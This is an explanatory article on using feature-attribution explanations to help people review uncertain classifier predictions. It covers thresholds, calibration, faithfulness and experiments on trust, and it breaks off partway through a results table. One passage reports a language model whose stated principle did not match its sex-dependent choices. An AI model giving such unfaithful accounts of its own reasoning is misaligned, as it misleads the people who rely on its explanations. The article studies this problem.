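# Explanations as an Aid to Reviewing Uncertain Model Predictions

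## Confidence scores, human review and feature attributions

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or benign and malignant tumours. Most classifiers assign a probability to each class. When the highest probability is low, the organisation running the model can send the case to a human reviewer instead of acting on the model's answer. The reviewer may also see an explanation, which usually shows the words or image regions that pushed the model towards or away from its answer. Since the late 2010s, researchers have run experiments to test whether these explanations improve decisions on doubtful cases.

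A discussion site that forbids abuse might receive the comment "A pathetic excuse for an argument, but thanks for the sources." Suppose the site's classifier gives "violation" a probability of 55% and "acceptable" 45%. Without human review, the software would remove the comment because it acts on the more likely class, however small the margin. *Sem-Detect* (2026), which presents a detector of AI-written peer reviews, describes the same problem with three classes. Probabilities of 0.51 for "AI-generated", 0.48 for "human-written" and 0.01 for a mixed class still produce the label "AI-generated", even when a false accusation is worse than a missed detection.

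The site sends the comment to a moderator, who can accept the model's answer and take the comment down, override it and leave the comment up, or escalate the case to someone with more expertise or time, perhaps a colleague who writes the site's policy. Accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance, and overriding a right one is under-reliance. Escalating postpones both risks but takes up a higher-paid person's time.

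### Which cases go to a person

The confidence of a prediction is usually the highest of its class probabilities. Deferral, the handing of a case to a reviewer, then takes one comparison:

$$\text{defer } x \quad \text{if} \quad \max_c \, p_c(x) < \tau$$

Here $p_c(x)$ is the probability of class $c$ for the input $x$, and $\tau$ (tau) is the confidence threshold. A prediction whose probability is below $\tau$ is a low-confidence prediction. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, set the threshold at 0.7, which would send the comment at 0.55 to the moderator. The hate-speech pipeline in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) was tuned to a much higher threshold of 0.965, so only near-certain predictions bypassed review. Withholding the model's answer on low-confidence cases is also called selective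 prediction.

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) recounts C. Chow's 1970 result that the best rule for rejecting doubtful cases is a confidence threshold that depends on the cost of abstaining. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) defines these costs for moderation. If $p$ is the probability that a comment is toxic, leaving it up has an expected cost of $C_{fn}\,p$, where $C_{fn}$ is the cost of a missed violation. Removing it has an expected cost of $C_{fp}(1-p)$, where $C_{fp}$ is the cost of a wrongful removal. A human decision has a fixed cost of $C_h$.

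Suppose either mistake carries a loss of 1 and a review carries a loss of 0.3. Acting on the more likely class then has an expected loss of one minus the confidence, so review is better whenever confidence is below 0.7. If a missed violation carries a loss of 2 instead, leaving the comment up is best only when $p$, the predicted probability of a violation, is below 0.15, and removing it is best only when $p$ is above 0.7. A person reviews everything in between. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyses this arrangement of two thresholds with human review between them.

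In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) instead cap the share of cases deferred to people, based on the available staff, and search for the pair of thresholds that gives the highest accuracy under that cap. They settled on deferring 1% of wildlife-camera images in a task of detecting whether an animal was present. Their accuracy figure includes human mistakes. Yadav's flat $C_h$ doesn't account for moderators' wrong decisions, each of which makes deferral less worthwhile than calculated.

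### Calibration

The sums are also reliable only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 60% of the predictions it makes with 60% confidence should be correct. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, which is calculated by grouping predictions into bins by confidence, then averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each.

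In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that neural networks of the time were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. A simple fix called temperature scaling worked well on most of their datasets. It divides the model's raw class scores by a single fitted number before turning them into probabilities. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that some newer families of networks were both accurate and well calibrated.

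Calibration still differs a good deal between models. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a calibration error of 2.0% for a decision model, a type of model that scores a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Its confidence averaged 82.6% and its accuracy was 81.5%, while the other nine models at the top of the same leaderboard were overconfident by 2.5 to 10.5 points. Calibration also depends on the task. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested Jev, a commercial decision model that returns a separate confidence score with each choice. When its confidence was 0.8 or more, Jev was right on 94.3% of Bluesky posts, which it had to class as safe or unsafe, and on 67.6% of Reddit comments, where it had to pick the exact community rule that a comment broke, if any.

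When a confidence threshold decides which predictions people review, errors made with high confidence never reach a reviewer, so no explanation can help with them. Yadav audited an unnamed commercial model on 142,658 comments and compared its probabilities with the share of human raters who called each comment toxic. Where the model's probability was 0.97, the average share of raters was 0.49.

Even a perfectly calibrated score gives a moderator little help with the comments that reach her. Of a hundred comments scored at 55%, about 55 break the rules. If she accepts the model's answer on all of them, she will be wrong about 45 times, and she can't tell from the score which times those are. She needs information that differs between comments with the same score. Her own reading of each comment provides some, and an explanation of how the model arrived at its score might too.

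### What a higher threshold costs

Raising the confidence threshold makes the automatic answers more accurate but requires more hours of human review. In the table below, the shares and accuracies come from Allahyar and colleagues' results. The hours are illustrative, based on a queue of 100,000 cases and a rate of 100 cases per reviewer per hour.

| Threshold | Cases deferred | Accuracy of the remaining automatic answers | Reviewer hours |
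|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.2% | 86.2% | 92 |
| 0.7 | 23.9% | 92.0% | 239 |
| 0.8 | 32.1% | 95.0% | 321 |
| 0.9 | 44.0% | 97.4% | 440 |

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 requires 201 more hours and removes about 4,600 wrong answers from the automatic stream. It also sends reviewers about 15,500 answers that were already right, so about three in four of the extra cases need no correction. Mazzoni and Failla's Bluesky results look similar. A threshold of 0.8 would defer 28.1% of the posts, and Jev's answer was right on roughly two thirds of those. Muric and Minton's simulations also show regions where additional review brings little benefit.

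Whether the review hours are worth paying for depends on wages and staffing. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, assume USD 20 an hour. At that rate, the 201 hours cost about USD 4,000, or less than a dollar for each wrong answer if the reviewers catch them all. Staffing is the harder limit. They simulated hate-speech review on Twitter, with moderators working down a list of posts ranked by a classifier. The number of moderators reported by the platform could have prevented only 24.5% of users' exposure to hate, on average across six languages. The simulated moderators reviewed the highest-scored posts rather than the uncertain ones, but reviewing uncertain posts would take time from the same staff.

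### Evidence and counter-evidence in one comment

A feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it pushed the model towards or away from a class. The simplest case is a linear text classifier, which keeps one weight per word, adds up the weights of the words it meets together with a constant baseline, and converts the sum $s$ into a probability with the formula $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. A sum of zero gives 50%. Suppose the discussion site uses such a classifier, with these invented weights for the class "violation" and zero for the other words in the comment:

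| Part of the comment | Contribution to "violation" |
|---|---|
| pathetic | +1.3 |
| excuse | +0.5 |
| thanks | −0.9 |
| sources | −0.5 |
| argument | −0.3 |
| baseline | +0.1 |
| **Sum** | **+0.2** |

A sum of 0.2 gives a probability of 0.55. "Pathetic" and "excuse" are the evidence for the predicted class and together contribute 1.8. "Thanks", "sources" and "argument" are the counter-evidence and together contribute −1.7, so the two nearly cancel. The probability alone doesn't distinguish this comment from one in which no word has much weight, which could also score 0.55. If the user had stopped after "argument", the sum would have been 1.6 and the probability 0.83. With a threshold of 0.7, the software would then have removed the comment without human review.

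Real cases are less clear-cut. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni give the example of a product review of a cooking utensil, which their neural network classed as positive with a probability of 0.514, against 0.486 for negative. One attribution method gave "comfortably" as the top evidence for the positive class, although the customer had written that the handles "didn't fit comfortably".

### How four methods compute their scores

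A neural network has no list of word weights to read off, so the scores have to be computed another way. Four methods recur in the experiments on human review.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the input by deleting words or greying out patches of an image, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficients of this linear model are the attribution scores. In the paper's medical example, sneezing and headache count as evidence for flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

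*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which scores each feature using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. SHAP reveals the features one at a time, records how the model's expected output changes with each, and averages these changes over every possible order. The scores and a baseline add up to the model's output. Because the number of feature combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, practical versions estimate the averages from samples.

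Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes the basic scheme, in which each neuron divides its share of the score among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. The total stays the same from layer to layer, and negative shares mark counter-evidence. *What is relevant in a text document?* applies the method to words.

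*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last layer of an image network that retains location information. It measures how strongly the class score responds to each pattern detector in that layer, then uses those values as weights to combine the detectors' maps into one heat map. The standard version shows only the regions that support the class, but reversing the sign of the response highlights those that count against it.

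These methods would roughly agree on the invented comment. For a linear model with independent features, SHAP multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from its average. If one comment in ten contains "thanks", that word scores −0.81 and the remaining −0.09 moves into the baseline. Bach and colleagues' linear example spreads the baseline evenly over the inputs, which would raise "pathetic" from 1.3 to 1.32. The methods can disagree much more on a neural network. For the same network's prediction on the utensil review, a version of LRP that scores whole phrases listed "not what I wanted" as evidence for the positive class, while a text version of Grad-CAM listed it as counter-evidence.

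### Faithful and plausible explanations

At least one of those two attributions must describe the network poorly, and the one that looks right to a reader may not be the accurate one. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The table of word weights above is faithful by construction because the classifier adds up those numbers.

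Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation looked absurd, but it exposed a real fault in the classifier. If it had highlighted "God" and "church" instead, most readers would have thought it a better explanation and missed the fault. Such an explanation can mislead a reviewer by giving her a reason that played no part in producing the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case where explanations carry legal consequences.

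Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing the input. If an attribution ranks "pathetic" first, deleting the word should lower the probability of a violation, and in the invented comment it falls from 0.55 to 0.25. A second test keeps only the top-ranked words and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Here "pathetic" alone gives 0.80, more than the full comment, because the words that counted against a violation are gone. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports the same effect on clinical triage cases, where a current decision model gave a higher probability when it received only the top-ranked clinical words than when it received the whole case description. In the paper's tests, LIME and a SHAP variant did better than both random scores and the simple method of leaving out one word at a time.

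Those baselines set a low standard. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM's heat maps with the effects of masking patches of 2,510 images. The rank correlation was 0.254, against 0.168 for an older method, where 1 would mean full agreement. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines another source of error, the bias of attribution methods toward certain words and positions in a text, in a setting where the model should not have linked either to a class. The tests rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions vary across tasks and models, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. A moderator working through a queue doesn't run these tests and can judge only whether the highlighted words look sensible.

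## Three purposes of an explanation and how they conflict

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni distinguished three purposes of an explanation and designed a test for each. On a moderated site, an explanation could win acceptance for the software, help moderators catch wrong removals, or help developers find faults in the classifier. These purposes can conflict. When the words highlighted as an explanation seem sensible, a moderator will probably accept the model's answer, which helps the software win acceptance but may let wrong removals through. A developer looking for faults would want something else from the same words.

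### Who asks, about which inputs, and what counts as success

Developers, auditors and regulators want to know how a model behaves across the whole range of inputs it will meet, including easy ones, and they often add inputs designed to provoke a fault. An explanation succeeds for them if it lets them predict the model's answers to new inputs, choose the better of two models, or state the rule a model follows. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues for moving decision support away from recommendations, but still counts verification, regulation and scientific discovery among the uses of explanations.

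People who must act on a prediction, or live with its consequences, ask why the model gave that answer. They ask about one input at a time, usually one with a confident prediction, because organisations act on those. The explanation succeeds as a justification if they accept the prediction. Explanations like this are trust-building explanations, meant to make people more willing to accept a prediction or a whole model. The motive is respectable, since Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that many AI applications find few users, partly for lack of trust. Miller also describes the field's running hypothesis that people will trust explainable systems because they understand them. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes the usual arrangement as "recommend and defend".

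In explanation-assisted review, a reviewer checks only the model's low-confidence predictions and decides whether each one is right. The explanation succeeds if her final decision is correct, whether or not she agrees with the model.

The same attribution scores may need to be displayed differently in each case. Miller's survey of the social sciences found that when people ask why something happened, they usually mean why it happened instead of something else. For the "pathetic excuse" comment, the moderator wants to know why the model chose "violation" over "acceptable". To justify the answer, the site could highlight only "pathetic" and "excuse". A moderator who is checking the answer also needs to see the counter-evidence in "thanks", "sources" and "argument".

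### Where justification and review part

Let $y$ be the true class, $\hat{y}$ the model's answer and $h$ the person's answer after she has seen the explanation. Justification succeeds when $h = \hat{y}$, and review succeeds when $h = y$. If the model is right, then $\hat{y} = y$ and the two conditions are the same. If the model is wrong, $h$ can't equal both, so at least one purpose fails. With two classes, exactly one fails. With three or more, both fail if the person rejects the model's wrong answer and chooses another wrong one.

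An explanation succeeds at revealing behaviour when a person's guess $g$ at the model's answer to a new input matches that answer. This resembles the condition for justification, but a person can predict an answer without endorsing it. For example, a moderator who knows the classifier well can predict that it will call the comment a violation and still decide to leave the comment up.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's justification test gives an explanation points when it leads people to the class the model predicted ($h = \hat{y}$), even when that class is wrong, because a convincing account of an error can show developers a weakness. The same explanation would lose points in a test of how well explanations support review.

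How much the conflict matters depends on how often the model is wrong. Call its accuracy on a set of cases $a$. Let $r$ be the share of right answers that the person follows, and $w$ the share of wrong answers that she follows. With two classes,

$$P(h=\hat{y}) = a\,r + (1-a)\,w$$

$$P(h=y) = a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

A fully persuaded reviewer follows every prediction, so $r$ and $w$ are both 1. Her agreement with the model is 100% and her accuracy is $a$, the same as the model's. If the model is right 95% of the time, so is she. On a doubtful queue where the model is right 55% of the time, she is also right 55% of the time, and the site has paid for her hours without improving accuracy.

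The difference between the two formulas is $(1-a)(2w-1)$, which is at most $1-a$. Agreement and accuracy can therefore differ by at most 5 percentage points on the confident cases, but by up to 45 on the doubtful ones. A team that tests its explanations on ordinary inputs, most of which the model gets right, may never notice that it has been measuring persuasion.

Suppose the moderator would decide 75% of comments correctly without the model. If explanations always persuade her to accept the model's prediction, her accuracy rises by 20 points on the confident set and falls by 20 on the doubtful set. Doubtful comments are probably harder for people too, and if she would get only 60% of them right on her own, the loss is 5 points.

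Partial persuasion does less damage. An explanation that makes the reviewer 5 points more likely to agree, whether the model is right or wrong, adds 4.5 points to her accuracy at $a = 0.95$ and half a point at $a = 0.55$. The main harm comes when an explanation raises $w$ more than it raises $r$. This happens more easily with a good reviewer, because she rejects most wrong answers to begin with and her $w$ has more room to rise.

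### What explanations do to agreement and accuracy

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues measured both quantities. They asked 320 people to judge from a short table of facts whether a student would pass a course, or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that was right on roughly 67% to 76% of cases. Three groups also read an explanation by the same model, in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

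People who read the neutral explanations followed the model significantly more often than people who saw only the prediction. Accuracy did not change significantly in any group. An exploratory breakdown suggests this is because agreement with wrong predictions rose at least as much as agreement with right ones. The extremely persuasive style raised agreement less than the neutral one did, so overly persuasive wording can make an explanation less convincing.

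This is roughly what the formula predicts for indiscriminate persuasion. At 70% accuracy, a 5-point rise in both $r$ and $w$ would add only 2 points to accuracy, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. Marusich and colleagues also did not select the cases for low confidence. On a low-confidence queue, the same persuasion would have added even less to accuracy.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favourable result for advice that came with explanations in ordinary language. People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. Taken at face value, explanations raised $r$ by 4.7 points and $w$ by 2.3. If these effects carried over unchanged, accuracy would rise by about 4.4 points on a set where the model is right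 95% of the time and by about 1.6 points on a doubtful queue. The paper warns against reading the contrast as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect.

Explanations meant to build trust can also fail to make people accept more advice. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), experts welcomed explanations of the software's advice, and several linked them to higher trust, but the number of suggestions they accepted did not change significantly. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding about. This is a concern if the explanation is meant to prompt a check, because an error would have been visible in the plan.

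### Warranted trust

Defenders of trust as a goal can reply that they never wanted blind agreement. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) give the best version of this reply in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. In their account, people trust a model to keep a "contract", which may be any stated behaviour, such as giving correct answers or not discriminating by race. The model is trustworthy if it can keep the contract. A person trusts it if she believes it can and accepts the risk that it can't. Her trust is warranted if it results from the model's trustworthiness.

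Jacovi and colleagues give trust based on a polished interface as an example of unwarranted trust. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so people who trust the polish will often be right. But if someone secretly damaged the model without changing the interface, those people would trust it just as much. The researchers propose testing whether trust is warranted by measuring it, making the model better or worse, and measuring it again. Only the part of the trust that changes with the model's quality is warranted. They also count it as a success when people distrust a model because it can't fulfill its contract, which is warranted distrust.

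They apply the idea to a model that is right only half the time. Suppose it scores credit applications and is more reliable for some groups of applicants than for others. An explanation that reveals this pattern lets a loan officer follow the model for the groups where it is more reliable and ignore it elsewhere, even though the model itself has not improved. In the notation above, $r$ goes up and $w$ goes down, which is what a reviewer needs. On this view, trusting a model to be correct means knowing what separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) likewise argues that trust should match what the system can do, not be raised for its own sake.

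The reply shows that trust and good review needn't conflict. But the designer of a trust-building explanation can no longer count $h = \hat{y}$ as success without asking why the person agreed and whether she would also have agreed with a wrong answer. Warranted trust depends on why the person trusts the model, while good review depends on the outcome of her decision, so an individual case can still meet one standard and fail the other.

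| | The model is right | The model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The explanation looks sensible and the reviewer accepts** | Justification and review both succeed | Justification succeeds, review fails |
| **The explanation looks odd and the reviewer overrides** | Justification and review both fail | Justification fails, review succeeds |

Suppose the model correctly flags the comment as breaking the site's rules, and a fluent explanation persuades the moderator to remove it. Justification and review have both succeeded. But if an equally fluent explanation would have persuaded her that the comment was acceptable, her trust is unwarranted. Jacovi and colleagues allow for this case, in which a trustworthy model receives unwarranted trust. Her trust does no harm here, but over the rest of the queue she will accept the model's wrong answers out of the same habit. Nobody can detect that harm from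 the cases the model got right.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) uses the term "warranted trust" more loosely, to cover any case in which a person drops a wrong answer for the AI's correct one, whatever the reason. Participants switched to the AI's answer in 48% of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, but also in 34% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. Much of the 48% may therefore reflect a general willingness to follow the AI. Even the 14-point gap need not come from judging the AI well, because people whose first answer was wrong may have been less sure of it.

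An explanation can look sensible even when the model's answer is wrong. Suppose the site's policy allows harsh words about an argument but forbids them about a person. The comment is then acceptable, and the model's answer is wrong. The explanation faithfully highlights "pathetic" and "excuse" as the words that raised the score, and they look like reasonable grounds for removal, so the moderator accepts the answer. The explanation has served its purpose as a justification, but the review has failed to catch the error.

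Her trust was warranted if the contract was that the classifier would respond to hostile language, which it did, but not if the contract was that it would be right about this comment, which it was not capable of. The reply therefore works for doubtful predictions only if the contract is correctness on the individual case. Warranted trust is then the same thing as the aim of review, and a general reputation for sound reasoning is no longer enough for it.

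Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". Suppose it correctly labels a message "Atheism", but a reviewer sees those words in the explanation and overrides the label. The explanation has failed both as a justification and as an aid to review. The reviewer was still right to distrust the classifier, because the explanation showed that it can't sort messages by subject. A developer would consider the same explanation a great success for exposing that flaw. The reviewer's mistake was to treat bad grounds for an answer as evidence that the answer was false. With only two classes to choose from, a model can be right for a silly reason quite often, so she would have done better to set the explanation aside and read the message.

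### Do people react to odd explanations at all?

Warranted trust requires people to respond to what an explanation contains. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested this in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* by asking 1,058 people to guess the ages of faces in photographs. Before guessing, most groups saw a prediction from the same fairly accurate model. Some also saw a saliency map, an image attribution that colours pixels according to their influence on a model's prediction. One group saw that model's own maps, another saw maps from a model that had learned to use the background of the photograph, and a third saw random blotches away from the face.

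Chu and colleagues measured error as the distance between a person's guess and the true age, and trust as the distance between the guess and the model's prediction. The first distance is zero when $h = y$, and the second is zero when $h = \hat{y}$.

| What people saw | Mean error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Prediction, no map | 8.4 |
| Prediction and the model's own map | 8.0 |
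| Prediction and a map from the background-reading model | 8.5 |
| Prediction and a random map | 8.7 |

The prediction helped people guess ages, but none of the maps significantly changed error or trust compared with the prediction alone. People who saw random maps rated the explanations 4.71 out of 7 for how clear and reasonable they seemed, against 5.37 for the genuine maps. One participant noticed that the software did a poor job of finding the face but accepted its predictions because the ages sounded about right. The experiment doesn't rule out a moderate effect, since random maps could have moved guesses away from the prediction by up to about a year and a half. Still, odd-looking explanations seem to put people off a prediction less than one might expect, which helps when the prediction is correct and does harm when it is wrong.

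*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) goes further and calls it a false assumption that explanations can calibrate trust. It cites experiments in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. When the model was wrong, participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. A designer who chose the condition users said they trusted most would have picked a poor one for catching errors.

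### Studies of model selection and prediction

Explanations have a mixed record at revealing behaviour too. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) showed two image models to people with machine-learning experience. One model had learned to detect buses and trains, and the other had learned from mislabelled images of cars, vans and trucks. After seeing 32 examples, participants had to say which model was more likely to be right about new images.

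Participants were right 67.8% of the time without explanations, 66.7% with Grad-CAM maps throughout, and 48.9% with maps from another method, SmoothGrad. Artificial "oracle" maps, which the researchers drew by simple rules to reveal the answer, raised accuracy only to 75.6%. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although the drop with SmoothGrad came close. In a second task, participants predicted whether a model would change its answer after part of an image was blurred, and again no map helped significantly. The sample was small, so the study could have missed modest benefits.

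The maps affected how people described the models. With oracle maps, 41.7% of participants mentioned that one model mistook cars for buses or trains, compared with 16.7% of those without explanations. The ordinary maps seem to have hidden something simpler. In the blurring task, 83.3% of people without explanations noticed that a "no bus or train" answer stayed the same after blurring, compared with only 12.5% of those with ordinary maps. Some people with ordinary maps offered theories about the angle of the vehicle or streaks of similar colour.

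In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), 173 participants guessed whether a classifier would label a hotel review genuine or fake, then edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence, watching the score change as they typed. When the classifier was BERT, a 2018 language model, they guessed its label correctly 57.1% of the time without explanations and 56.4% with explanations from LIME. None of the explanations in the study significantly improved the guesses.

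Editing gave a different result. One group saw highlighted words in each review and lists of the 20 words most strongly tied to each class, both taken from a simple linear model that imitated BERT. When the explanations were later taken away, this group still lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points on average, compared with 6.1 for the LIME group and 9.2 for people who had never had explanations. A list of words that matter across all reviews was more useful for learning how the model behaves than highlights on one review at a time, which are what a reviewer usually gets.

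Both experiments used attribution methods whose accuracy nobody could check directly. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by using an invented classifier. It labelled wavy curves according to whether they contained a particular peak or valley, and a heat map marked the place. The 200 participants had to predict the label. When the heat map was fully correct, they were right 69.0% of the time. When only 70% of the marked region was correct, their accuracy fell to 54.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. So people can use an attribution to predict a model's output if the attribution is accurate enough. But even with fully correct heat maps, only 14 of 51 people could name the pattern the classifier used.

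Language models can write explanations of their own answers, and these explanations contain information about how the models behave. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave each explanation to other models, which had to predict the original model's answer to a slightly different question. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, but 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models into giving the wrong answer.

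In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it swerved into the men. Someone who read only the first answer would have seen a good justification for the choice but misunderstood how the model behaves.

Explanations helped people less than they helped the predicting models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing GPT-4's explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Sometimes an explanation turned a correct guess into a wrong one. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, a participant read GPT-4's comparison of mail carriers with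 people in more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that it would call police work dangerous.

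## The 2019 experiment that tested all three purposes

In November 2019, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, of Imperial College London, presented an experiment with a separate task for each purpose of an explanation. Earlier studies had asked people to guess a classifier's output from highlighted words, or to choose the better of two classifiers. This one tested the same nine explanation methods on all three tasks, including one in which people had to resolve uncertain predictions. LIME, which fits a small linear model around one input, was the best method for justifying predictions, but it did only about as well as randomly chosen words when people had to resolve uncertain ones.

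### The classifiers and the nine methods

The models were small convolutional networks, which turn each word into a list of numbers and slide filters along the text. Each filter responds to certain sequences of two, three or four words. The network keeps each filter's strongest response and passes these values through a hidden layer to get a probability for each class. One network classified Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. The other classified abstracts from arXiv, a site where scientists post their papers, as computer science, mathematics or physics.

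Both worked well on ordinary inputs, with F1 scores (which penalise both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.90 for the reviews and 0.94 for the abstracts. The reviews were harder to classify because many mention good and bad points of a product, whereas a few keywords often reveal an abstract's subject.

Two of the nine methods were baselines that picked fragments of the text at random, one choosing single words and the other phrases of two to four words. LIME scored single words. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT each came in a word version and a phrase version, where a phrase's score is the sum of its words' scores. DeepLIFT is related to LRP. It takes the difference between the network's output for the text and its output for a blank reference input, and passes that difference back through the network.

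Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni built the last two methods themselves. Grad-CAM-Text adapts Grad-CAM from images to phrases. The other method trains decision trees to imitate the final layers of the network, then lists the phrases that determined a given text's path through the tree.

### The three tasks and their scores

| Purpose | Texts used | What participants saw | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
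| Revealing behaviour | A good and a worse classifier gave the same answer | The text, the answer, and each classifier's evidence highlighted | Which classifier was more reasonable |
| Justification | Confidence above 0.9 | Three fragments of evidence, without the text | The class of the text |
| Review | Confidence below 0.7 | The predicted class, all the probabilities, three fragments of evidence and three of counter-evidence, without the text | The class of the text |

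Each task used 100 texts from each dataset, chosen so that the classifier was wrong about half of them. With nine methods, that made 900 questions per task and dataset. For the reviews, three workers answered each question, from a total of 367 on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. The abstracts required some knowledge of the subjects, so the researchers recruited 121 graduates and postgraduate students in computer science, mathematics, physics and engineering, and each question was answered by just one person.

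Participants also stated whether they were confident. The explanation method gained 1 point for a confident correct answer and 0.5 for an unconfident one, and lost the same amounts for wrong answers. In the first two tasks, participants could also state no preference, which scored 0. The review task did not offer this option because participants could always rely on the probabilities. An answer was correct if it matched the true class in the review task, or the classifier's own answer in the justification task.

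The scale combines accuracy and confidence in one number, so an average of 0.5 could mean that everyone was right but unsure, or that everyone was sure and three quarters were right. A method can therefore score higher by making people more confident in answers they would have given anyway.

### Three cases from the review task

One question came from the review of kitchen tongs whose conflicting attributions appeared earlier. The participant read that the classifier predicted "positive", with a probability of 0.514. Below that came the six fragments, with the counter-evidence presented as evidence for the other class. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni list what each method picked out, and the table shows two of the three fragments for each class:

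| Method | Evidence for "positive" | Evidence for "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | comfortably / helps | not / else |
| LRP, phrases | not what I wanted / are hard, not | in my hand and / . The tips open |
| Grad-CAM-Text | comfortably in my hand / I wanted : These | not rubbery texture like / not what I wanted |
| Random phrases | be ok / could actually cook | this helps someone else / wanted something I |

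The participant then chose a class and said whether she was confident. The correct answer was "positive", although the review complains about the size of the tongs and their hard tips. Someone who read LRP's phrases for their meaning would probably have answered "negative". LIME's words "comfortably" and "helps" suggest the right answer only when read out of context. Even someone who read the whole review might have got it wrong.

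LRP did much better on an abstract that the classifier labelled physics, with a probability of 0.48 for that class and only 0.07 for the correct one, computer science. As evidence for physics, LRP listed "armed bandit settings with", "the Wasserstein distance" and "derive policy gradients". Policy gradients belong to machine learning, as do bandit problems, in which a program learns by trial and error which option gives the highest reward. The participant recognised the vocabulary and confidently chose computer science, so LRP scored a full point.

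The explanation was useless as a justification, but it helped because the words it quoted under the wrong heading happened to show the abstract's subject. A reviewer with some knowledge of machine learning would have seen the same words by reading the abstract.

In another case the classifier gave 0.552 to mathematics, 0.340 to physics and 0.108 to computer science, the correct answer. The abstract described a way of adapting vectors to artificial intelligence. LRP's third phrase of counter-evidence was "to artificial intelligence". LIME also picked out "intelligence", but as a single word, followed by "scalar" and "field", which suggest mathematics or physics. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend showing the top words of LRP and DeepLIFT with their context, and this case suggests that LIME's words need context too.

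### What the scores show

The table gives the average scores for justification and review. The last two columns split the review scores into cases where the classifier was right and cases where it was wrong. Each group had 50 texts, so the overall review score is the average of the two.

| Method | Justification: Amazon / arXiv | Review: Amazon / arXiv | Review on Amazon: right / wrong | Review on arXiv: right / wrong |
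|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.53 / −0.43 | 0.32 / −0.30 |
| Random phrases | 0.12 / 0.29 | −0.01 / 0.02 | 0.54 / −0.55 | 0.29 / −0.25 |
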